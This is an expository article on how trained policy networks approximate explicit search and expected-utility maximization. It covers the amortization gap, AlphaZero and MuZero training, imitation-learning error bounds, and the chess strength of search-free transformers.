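# Trained policies versus explicit search: how amortized decision-making departs from expected-utility maximization

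## Deciding by search and deciding by a trained network

In amortized decision-making, an agent chooses actions using a trained network that stores the results of earlier optimization. In explicit search, the agent generates possible futures at the time of the decision, evaluates them, and picks an action by comparing them. For example, a chess engine may search millions of continuations before each move, while a trained network can take in the board and output a move milliseconds later without examining any, relying on optimization that finished before the game began. Both methods approximate expected-utility maximization, which means always choosing an action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Neither achieves it in a problem as large as chess, and they fall short in different ways.

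### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define roughly as follows. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (a chess position, say, or the joint angles of a robot) and picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a new state, possibly a random one, and a number called the reward. The horizon is the number of steps before the problem ends. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

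$$J_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In chess, one can set every reward to zero until the game ends and then give 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the expected future return from a situation, or from an action taken in it. The action version, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

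$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ picks there. The superscript matters, because an action has a value only given what the agent will do afterwards. A queen sacrifice wins the game for a player who sees the mate that follows, and loses it for one who doesn't.

Expected utility is the same kind of average. An action with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has expected utility 5, so it ranks above an action that always gives 4. If utility is the return, an expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$, where the star means the agent also acts optimally afterward.

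### Why exact maximization is out of reach

The starred quantity can take an enormous amount of computation to find. An agent with $b$ options at each of $d$ steps faces $b^d$ sequences of actions. If each action can also turn out in $c$ ways by chance, the count rises to $(bc)^d$. In chess, if $b = 30$, two half-moves (one by each side) give 900 sequences, six give 729 million, and ten give about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. A machine checking a billion sequences a second would need a week to check every sequence of ten half-moves and 17 years to check every sequence of twelve.

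In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the number of variations in a full game of chess. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, restates his figures. There are around 30 legal moves per position, hence roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, and a typical game has about 40 such pairs, which gives $10^{120}$ variations. Alpha–beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice. With perfect move ordering, it roughly halves the exponent, which still leaves something like $10^{59}$ lines.

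So real search programs approximate. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed stopping partway and scoring the position with an approximate formula, assuming that the opponent always finds the best reply. Shannon also distinguished a "Type A" program, which follows every continuation, from a "Type B" program, which follows only a selection. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is selective. It grows a tree of continuations one node at a time, guided by estimates of which moves are promising. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of nodes MCTS examines to choose one move.

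Explicit search is therefore an approximation too, but unlike with a trained network, the user can get a closer approximation for a particular decision by searching longer.

### Solving each case afresh, or fitting once

The contrast takes a compact form in Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Let $f(a;s)$ be the quality of action $a$ in situation $s$. (Amos minimizes a cost, but flipping the sign changes nothing.) Search solves a new problem for every situation it meets:

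$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a f(a;s).$$

Amortization solves one large problem in advance. It looks for network parameters $\theta$ that do well on average over a training distribution $p$ of situations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\left[\,f(\pi_\theta(s);s)\,\right].$$

After training, the network makes each decision in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. In what Amos calls a fully amortized model, the network has no access to $f$ when it makes a decision and maps the situation directly to an answer.

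Unlike the first formula, the second takes an average over a distribution. A situation that appears once in a million training examples barely affects that average, so training barely penalizes a terrible action there. The objective in search does not discount rare situations this way, though a bad evaluation formula can make search overlook other things.

Often designers train the network on solved examples instead, penalizing the squared distance between its output and the correct answer. When the examples are an expert's recorded actions, this is called behavioral cloning. Training on squared distance can fail when several answers are equally good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the examples contain both, the output that minimizes squared error is the mean of the two, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. Another drawback, which Amos lists,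 is that squared distance treats two errors of equal size as equally bad even if one has far worse consequences.

The advantage of amortization is speed. In a test with a simulated humanoid (45 numbers describe its state and 17 torques move its joints), Amos ran a trained policy on a batch of 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds. A standard gradient-based optimizer, maximizing the same value estimate from scratch, took about 1,000 times as long. But the policy must first be trained. If training takes an amount of computation $C$, one search takes $c_s$ and one forward pass takes $c_n$, amortization saves computation overall only after more than $C/(c_s - c_n)$ decisions. Amos concedes that in many applications, training the model takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

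Planning and learning also differ in what they store. Moerland and colleagues describe planning as storing a local solution, which is valid around the current state and discarded after use, and learning as storing a global solution that covers the whole state space.

### Where the word comes from

Amos defines amortizing, in *Amortized optimization-based reasoning and AI*, as spreading an upfront cost over time. The term entered this field through statistical inference, which works back from observations to their hidden causes. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) noted in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* that people recognize a scene within a few hundred milliseconds, yet probabilistic inference in a rich model is slow. They argued that people and robots should not solve each problem from scratch, because they face many similar ones and can do part of the work beforehand.

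Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, turned this into a hypothesis about human thinking. They objected that the usual inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. In their first experiment, 146 people read about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and judged who would defect. One question contained a simpler one as a component. Among people who saw the simpler question first, answers to it weakly predicted answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). This relation disappeared among people who saw the harder question first. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster after the simpler one. The people in these experiments were reusing answers in a strict sense, by retrieving a stored result. A network's reuse is looser, since it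 must also produce answers for situations that no one solved for it.

Researchers extended inference from causes to actions by treating "the agent acted optimally" as an observation and inferring the actions that would explain it. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to classify algorithms along two axes. The first is whether an algorithm optimizes afresh for each situation (iterative) or learns a function that maps situations to answers (amortised). The second is whether it produces a single-step policy or a plan several steps long. The paper classifies planning algorithms as iterative methods that produce plans, and most reinforcement learning without a model of the environment as amortised methods that produce policies.

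Writers on AI safety often call iterative optimization "direct optimization", but *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) uses "direct" for the opposite, a policy network that produces its output in one pass.

### Most strong systems mix the two

The distinction applies more clearly to individual computations than to whole systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches with a known model of the game but also uses a trained policy and a trained value function. Moerland and colleagues point out that it therefore counts as planning by one common definition and as learning by another. Combining the two is appealing because it reduces the number of lines to examine, which is $b^d$. The trained policy proposes a few promising moves, which lowers $b$, and the trained value function scores a position without playing it out, which lowers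 $d$. Considering three moves at each of six half-moves gives 729 lines, compared with 729 million for all 30 moves.

Choosing which options to search can contribute more to a decision than the search itself. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) describes a vehicle that must choose among about 1,125 stops to keep a network of sensors charged. A learned proposal narrows the options to 32, and a short search compares them. Replacing the learned proposal with a uniform one lowered sensor survival by 8.8 points. Adding the search to the learned proposal kept roughly 3.5 more sensors alive in one setting. That benefit appeared once the search tree reached one step past the first choice, and it levelled off at greater depths.

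A network can also learn the search procedure itself. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that drafts a short plan, simulates its consequences in a learned world model and revises it a fixed number of times. The controller needs 20 simulated steps per plan, compared with 45,000 for a search method that samples many candidate plans and concentrates on the best. On a task of pushing a T-shaped object into place, the controller succeeded 94% of the time and the search 34% when both replanned after every block of actions. When they replanned after every five blocks, the controller succeeded 88% of the time and the search 90%. The controller was 36 times as fast in the first case and 7 times as fast in the second.

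### The amortization gap and its three parts

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much accuracy is lost to amortization in generative models where an encoder network guesses the hidden variables behind each data point. They compared the encoder's guesses with guesses optimized separately for each point and called the difference the amortization gap. The gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) on handwritten digits, 4.22 on images of clothing, and 37.47 on a simplified set of small photographs. As the data got harder, it grew larger than the other source of error they measured, the simplicity of the permitted guesses. These figures come from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain them.

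Marino and colleagues carried the concept over to policies, comparing a policy network with the best policy of the same mathematical form. Decision-making calls for a wider yardstick: the expected return lost by using the trained network in place of the optimization that training aimed to approximate. Write $J$ for expected return, $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ for that optimization, $\pi_{\text{teach}}$ for the behavior that the training signal actually recommends, $\pi_{\text{rep}}$ for the closest match to it that the network could represent, and $\pi_\theta$ for the network as trained. Then

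$$J(\pi_{\text{opt}}) - J(\pi_\theta) = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{opt}}) - J(\pi_{\text{teach}})}_{\text{teacher}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{teach}}) - J(\pi_{\text{rep}})}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{rep}}) - J(\pi_\theta)}_{\text{generalization}}.$$

(A term can be negative. A network that copies a noisy teacher may average out the noise and beat it.)

A network trained to copy a teacher's decisions also copies the teacher's mistakes, even if the copy is perfect. The training examples may come from human games, a shallow search, or a value estimate that is itself a network. Going back to explicit optimization does not necessarily remove these errors. Amos warns that directly maximizing a learned value estimate can find actions that score highly on the estimate but work badly on the real system.

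The network is also limited in what it can represent. When Cremer and colleagues gave their models larger encoders, the gap on the clothing images fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, which suggests that limited capacity caused only part of the gap. Complexity theory shows that a fixed number of layers limits what a network can compute, however well it is trained.

The last term covers errors on situations the network did not train on (strictly, it also includes any failure of training to find the best parameters). A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift. Reducing the previous term can increase this one because, as *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues, an overly expressive network fits its training set too closely and generalizes worse. As a safeguard, Amos suggests scoring the network's answer with $f$ and passing the bad cases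 to a slower optimizer. This works when $f$ is quick to compute, but in chess nobody can compute the exact value of a move.

When the goal changes, search can use the new utility function on the next decision. A one-pass policy has the old utility function built into its parameters, and Marino and colleagues conclude that it cannot adapt to a new objective without further training.

### Elo, best responses and Nash equilibrium

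In games, researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A player's predicted score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a lead of 100 rating points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. After each game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A rating has meaning only within the pool of opponents that produced it, and it reduces all results against that pool to one number.

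That compression can hide a lot, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy. Here it is to play paper every time, which wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose each option at random a third of the time. Against an opponent who does this, all three options have the same expected utility, so a player loses nothing by randomizing and gives the opponent no pattern to exploit. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game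 on average, whoever the opponent is.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against the strategy than against perfect play. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.1 per round, but would break even in a pool of opponents who all choose at random and earn the same Elo rating as everyone else.

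## How a network learns to imitate search

AlphaZero learns only from its own search. It searches from each position, trains a network to predict the results, and uses the improved network to guide the next search. DeepMind first built this loop for Go, in AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the program started from random moves and later won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten human champions.

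### AlphaZero's loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) start with random network parameters and supply only the rules of the game. The network takes a position $s$ and has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each of 4,672 encoded chess moves. The program then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head gives a single number $v$ that estimates the result for the player to move, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

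Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of MCTS. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree built so far. At every node it takes the move with the highest score on

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(s,a)}\,P(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, or prior, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far. The visits to all the moves from that node add up to $N_{\text{total}}$. The constant $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position as a new node and passes its value back up the path to update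 the averages, switching the sign at each half-move because the players alternate.

Braun (2026) gives an example in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* of how search can overrule the network. The policy head prefers a move that wins a pawn, but the opponent has a dangerous reply. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 simulations have run and $c$ is 1.5. The pawn capture has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value that has fallen to 0.05. A safer move has a prior of 0.2, 15 visits and an average value of 0.20. The capture scores $0.05 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times 10/81 \approx 0.16$, and the safer move scores $0.20 + 1.5 \times 0.2 \times 10/16 \approx 0.39$, so the next simulation goes to the safer move, as will many later ones.

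When the simulations finish, each move's share of the visits becomes the policy head's training target, written $\pi_a$. During training, AlphaZero then picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, while in matches it plays the most visited move. Training also adds noise to the priors at the root, since a low prior can keep a good move out of the search. When the game ends, its result $z$ becomes the value head's target for every position in the game. The updated network plays the next games.

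AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best previous one and switched only if the new one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to play the games and 64 to train the network. Braun's run used a single machine with eight graphics processors for two and a half days and completed 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion simulations.

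### The loss

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; k\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the policy head gives to move $a$.

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the value head outputs 0.4 and the player wins, the error is $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$. Since the mean minimizes squared error, the value head learns the expected result when both sides continue to play with search.

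The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the policy head's probabilities with the shares of visits. If the search made 600 of its 800 visits to one move and 200 to another, a policy head that outputs 75% and 25% gets a loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. An even split gets 0.69. Putting 99% on the favorite gets 1.16, because the loss rises steeply when the network gives little probability to a move that the search visited often.

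The last term penalizes large parameters, which limits overfitting, and the constant $k$ sets its strength.

Braun's value head outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so the network can distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing. Braun also adds two small terms that train the network to predict the search result at the next move and the number of moves left in the game.

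### Why the search is a better player than the network

The loop works only if the visit shares are a better policy than the priors that guided the search. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution of a specific optimization problem. As simulations accumulate, the visit shares approach the distribution $y$ over moves that maximizes

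$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y_a \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y).$$

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations. As $N$ grows, the search therefore relies less on the network's priors and more on the values it has found.

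The best $y$ therefore has an average value at least as high as the prior's. Choosing $y = P$ would make the penalty zero and leave just the prior's average value, so the best $y$ must score at least that much after subtracting its own penalty, which is never negative. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that this distribution is essentially the one at which every move gets the same score in the selection formula. This helps explain the rule of always visiting the top-scoring move, since each visit lowers that move's bonus and so tends to even out the scores.

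The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates $Q$, which come from the value head. Silver and colleagues note that errors tend to cancel when MCTS averages over many positions, whereas alpha–beta search passes the largest errors up to the root.

The search also needs enough simulations for the visit shares to get close to the ideal distribution. If that distribution stayed fixed during the search, no move's share would be off by more than $(A-1)/(A+N)$, where $A$ is the number of legal moves and $N$ is the number of simulations. With 30 legal moves, this bound is 3.5 percentage points after 800 simulations but 36 points after 50. Grill and colleagues computed the ideal distribution directly and used it instead of the visit shares. Their version performed consistently well across search budgets, while the original got much worse with few simulations.

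### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed a more general form of the same loop, which they called expert iteration. It pairs a slow expert, usually a tree search, with a fast apprentice, usually a network. In each round the apprentice plays games against itself, and the expert works out what to do in positions from those games. A new apprentice then trains on the expert's answers and guides the expert in the next round. In ordinary imitation learning, a fixed teacher limits how good the student can get. Expert iteration raises that limit each round, by an amount that depends on how much better the search plays than the network and how much of that advantage the next network can learn.

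Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. Their first expert was plain MCTS, with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. The network they trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it, using one forward pass per move. They then used the network's probabilities to guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. The network slowed the search by a factor of two, but this was a small loss compared with the gain, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

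### MuZero: searching in a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One function converts the board or screen into a hidden state, an array of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A third takes any hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. MCTS then runs on hidden states instead of real positions.

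In training, MuZero starts from a recorded position and feeds in the next five actions the player took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares, the predicted value with the return, and the predicted reward with the actual reward. The hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

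Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search contributes to learning by replacing MuZero's objective with Q-learning on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Q-learning uses no search and trains value estimates on observed rewards plus later value estimates. With the same network and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. Across the Atari games, the policy trained with search also played well when it chose moves without search, and the researchers suggest that it had "learned to internalise the benefits of search."

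### Positions the searching player never reached

In chess, a network trained to imitate search still plays much worse without it. Braun's final network had a rating of 1,658 alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. This is partly because the loss is averaged over positions from the training games, which AlphaZero played with search. A network playing alone will sooner or later choose a move that the search would have rejected. This leads to positions that the searching player tended to avoid, so the network has had less training on them and is more likely to make another mistake.

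Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound on the damage. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the imitator departs from the expert's choice, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

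$$\varepsilon T^2.$$

The imitator might make its first error at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of at most about $\varepsilon$ at each, and an error can spoil up to $T$ steps.

If a network has an independent 1% chance of error on each move, its chance of playing a 40-move game without error is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. The expected loss is 0.4 moves if each error spoils only that move, but about 7.2 moves if the first error also spoils every later move. In an 80-move game, the chance of no errors falls to 45%, and the expected loss when the first error spoils the rest of the game rises to about 25 moves, three and a half times the loss over 40 moves.

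Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to let the learner act, record the states that it reaches, ask the expert what to do in them, and retrain on all the data collected so far. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states, the bound becomes

$$u\,\varepsilon T,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. When a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can consult the expert as it goes.

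Expert iteration uses the same remedy, taking its training positions from the apprentice's own games. In the Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues first trained a network on 100,000 positions from games played by search, then added three batches of 100,000 from the network's own games. Its rating rose by 120 points, but the dataset also quadrupled in size, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from having the right positions. AlphaZero instead trains on games played by its search.

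The quadratic bound is less worrying for a game like chess than it looks, because a game has only one result. In the 40-move example, the imitator matches the expert on every move in 67% of games, so its errors can change the result in at most 33%. The bound is a greater concern for tasks that can incur a penalty at every step, such as keeping a car on the road.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the amount of expert data required need not grow with the length of the task if three conditions hold. The learner must train on the logarithmic loss, which is the form of AlphaZero's policy term, the total reward must have a fixed range, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step. The worst-case proof of quadratic growth allows an unrelated policy at each step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the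 gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the task got longer.

However, their main results also assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which is doubtful for a network that must do in one forward pass what the search does with 800. A quadratic bound can remain even with the logarithmic loss. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives one for imitators that round continuous actions, such as steering angles, to a limited set of values, and proves lower bounds that generally match it.

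All these bounds depend on how often the imitator errs, which can be a poor guide to how well it plays. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to match the search's visit shares. The first picked a different move from the search in 47.0% of positions and the second in 47.7%, yet the second was stronger by 50 rating points. When two moves are about equally good, the search visits both, so the loss for matching visit shares barely penalizes the network for preferring the one the search didn't choose. This leaves more of the network's capacity for positions where the choice matters. The second network was only 120 points weaker than the later version that played about evenly against the search, so most of its disagreements must have done little harm to its play.

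### When the search's favorite is the wrong move to copy

The strongest chess network that plays without search comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's recipe. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that this network suffers from the difference in positions and from a mismatched training target, because the visit shares it learns to predict are only a noisy proxy for the move with the best chance of winning without search.

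Some of the noise comes from how visits accumulate. Grill and colleagues point out that when a search finds a strong continuation late, it may need many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it. The exploration bonus also sends visits to every move with an appreciable prior, and the cross-entropy loss then trains the network to keep some probability on all of them. Miłosz and colleagues show an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves gives checkmate. The network puts 68.7% on the mate and 26.6% on a check that doesn't mate. Always playing the most probable move wins immediately, but sampling from the network's probabilities misses the mate 31% of the time.

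Another problem arises even if the network always plays its top move. The search's estimates assume strong play later on, so most of the visits may go to a sacrifice whose follow-up the network cannot find alone. The network would then have done better with a quieter move that the search ranked second. A perfect copy of the search would avoid this problem because it would find the follow-up too.

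The network's failures on chess puzzles suggest that a network trained to imitate search often rates the right move highly without ranking it first. When its top choice is wrong, its second choice is the solution 71% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both mismatches by training the network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for results instead of for matching visit counts. About 2,000 training steps brought only small gains.

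## How strong chess networks are without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score billions of moves by search, then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict those scores. The difference in strength between a transformer and Stockfish estimates the amortization gap, the strength a network loses by copying a search, in rating points. AlphaZero's results do not show this gap directly because the search its network copies runs on an earlier version of the same network, whereas Stockfish stayed fixed throughout training.

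### ChessBench

The dataset, ChessBench, starts from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. This would have taken a single machine 24 years.

Stockfish scores moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a win percentage:

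$$w = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of five pawns becomes 86%. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the networks to predict the right bin.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" compared three training targets. An action-value network takes a position and a move and predicts the win percentage after that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. A state-value network takes only a position, so the program tries each legal move and plays the one that leaves the opponent in the worst position. This is technically a search one half-move deep, though researchers usually count it as playing without search. A network trained by behavioral cloning predicts Stockfish's top-ranked move directly and needs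 only one forward pass per decision.

The three largest networks predict action values and have 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. They could not have played well by memorizing positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the positions in a test set of 10,000 chess puzzles also appeared in training.

### Ratings with and without search

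Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. They entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. One plays the policy head's top move, one scores every legal move with the value head and plays the best, and one runs MCTS with 400 simulations.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 ms |
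| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Transformer, 9M parameters | 2025 | 88.9% | 15 ms |
| Transformer, 136M parameters | 2259 | 94.5% | 32 ms |
| Transformer, 270M parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
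| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |

The largest transformer is 412 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% in games between them. Stockfish normally spends most of its time on promising moves, but the labelling procedure weakened the teacher by making it spend 50 milliseconds on every move, however bad. When Stockfish could divide the same total time freely, it gained 224 points. About a third of the 636-point gap between the transformer and ordinary Stockfish therefore comes from the teacher's weakness, and the rest comes from imperfect copying.

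Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Using only the value head to look one half-move ahead recovered 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Leela's value-only version was still 440 points weaker than its full search, though it took as long per move because the researchers evaluated its moves one at a time.

The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. A puzzle is a short sequence with a known solution, while a game requires dozens of good moves in a row, in positions that may have no striking solution.

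### Why the rating depends on the opponents

The 270M-parameter transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. The tournament ratings are scaled so that this network scores 2299 there too. If 2895 and 2299 were on a single scale, the 596-point difference would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 97%.

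Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why their network rated higher against humans than against programs, without testing which matters most. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil the win. Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the two groups' ratings. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes that humans miss. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses to programs, which supports the last reason. They described the network's style as aggressive and optimistic. In one game against a human, it sacrificed a piece in a move that Stockfish evaluated as unsound, but the opponent didn't find the right defense and blundered six moves later. The sacrifice was a mistake that happened to be hard for a human to exploit rather than a learned trap,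 since the network's training labels came from Stockfish and took no account of human error.

The top of the Lichess scale is also a poor guide to human strength. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) checked the accounts behind samples of rated Lichess games. Declared programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 12–42% of the data at ratings from 2800 to 2900, and 76–98% above 3000.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls on which human titles depend. The only results they found from outside online play are in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where Leela's network, without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

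Even the ranking of the networks can change with the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same three transformers against Stockfish and got 2403 for the smallest, 2584 for the middle one and 2505 for the largest. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters improved the rating in both sets of results, but then doubling the size improved it in only one.

### What limits the copy

None of the three large transformers overfit, so their remaining errors do not come mainly from failing to generalize from the training positions to similar ones. In smaller experiments, networks with 7 million parameters or more overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000.

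Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether a stronger teacher or more layers would improve a 9-million-parameter network. Giving Stockfish, the teacher, ten times as long to score each move barely helped, and puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%. A deeper network can do more steps in sequence, as search does, but with the total number of parameters held fixed, the benefit ran out at about 16 layers. The 8-layer network solved 79.5% of puzzles, the 16-layer network 81.3% and the 32-layer network 79.5%.

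The choice of training positions mattered far more. The main experiments used each distinct position equally often. Sampling positions as often as they occur in real games instead reduced puzzle accuracy from 83.3% to 49.9%. Real games repeat the same openings, so a network trained this way gets less practice on other positions.

The training target also affected playing strength. With labels from the same games, the action-value network finished 492 rating points above the behavioral-cloning network, and the state-value network finished 257 points above it. But the action-value network had about 30 times as many labels as the others, because each position has about 30 legal moves. When all three networks trained on 40 million labels, the action-value network led behavioral cloning by 252 points and the state-value network led it by 264, so the two value networks performed about equally.

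Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioral cloning did worse because its labels contain less information. A label that gives only the best move is the same whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses at once. The Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues support this, since their network played better when it learned the share of search visits each move received instead of only the search's top choice. However, the value networks ran once per legal move, so some of their advantage may come from using about 30 times as much computation per decision.

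### Failures that ratings hide

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The ChessBench networks receive the current position, castling rights and move counters, but no record of earlier positions. If a position has already occurred twice, moving into it again may turn a win into a draw, but the network's input is the same as if the position were new, so no amount of training on that input can fix the problem.

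A check added outside the network replaces a move's predicted win percentage with 50% if the move would complete a threefold repetition. This works only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the network into a position where it cannot avoid repeating. Leela's networks also receive the previous seven positions, with markers for repetitions.

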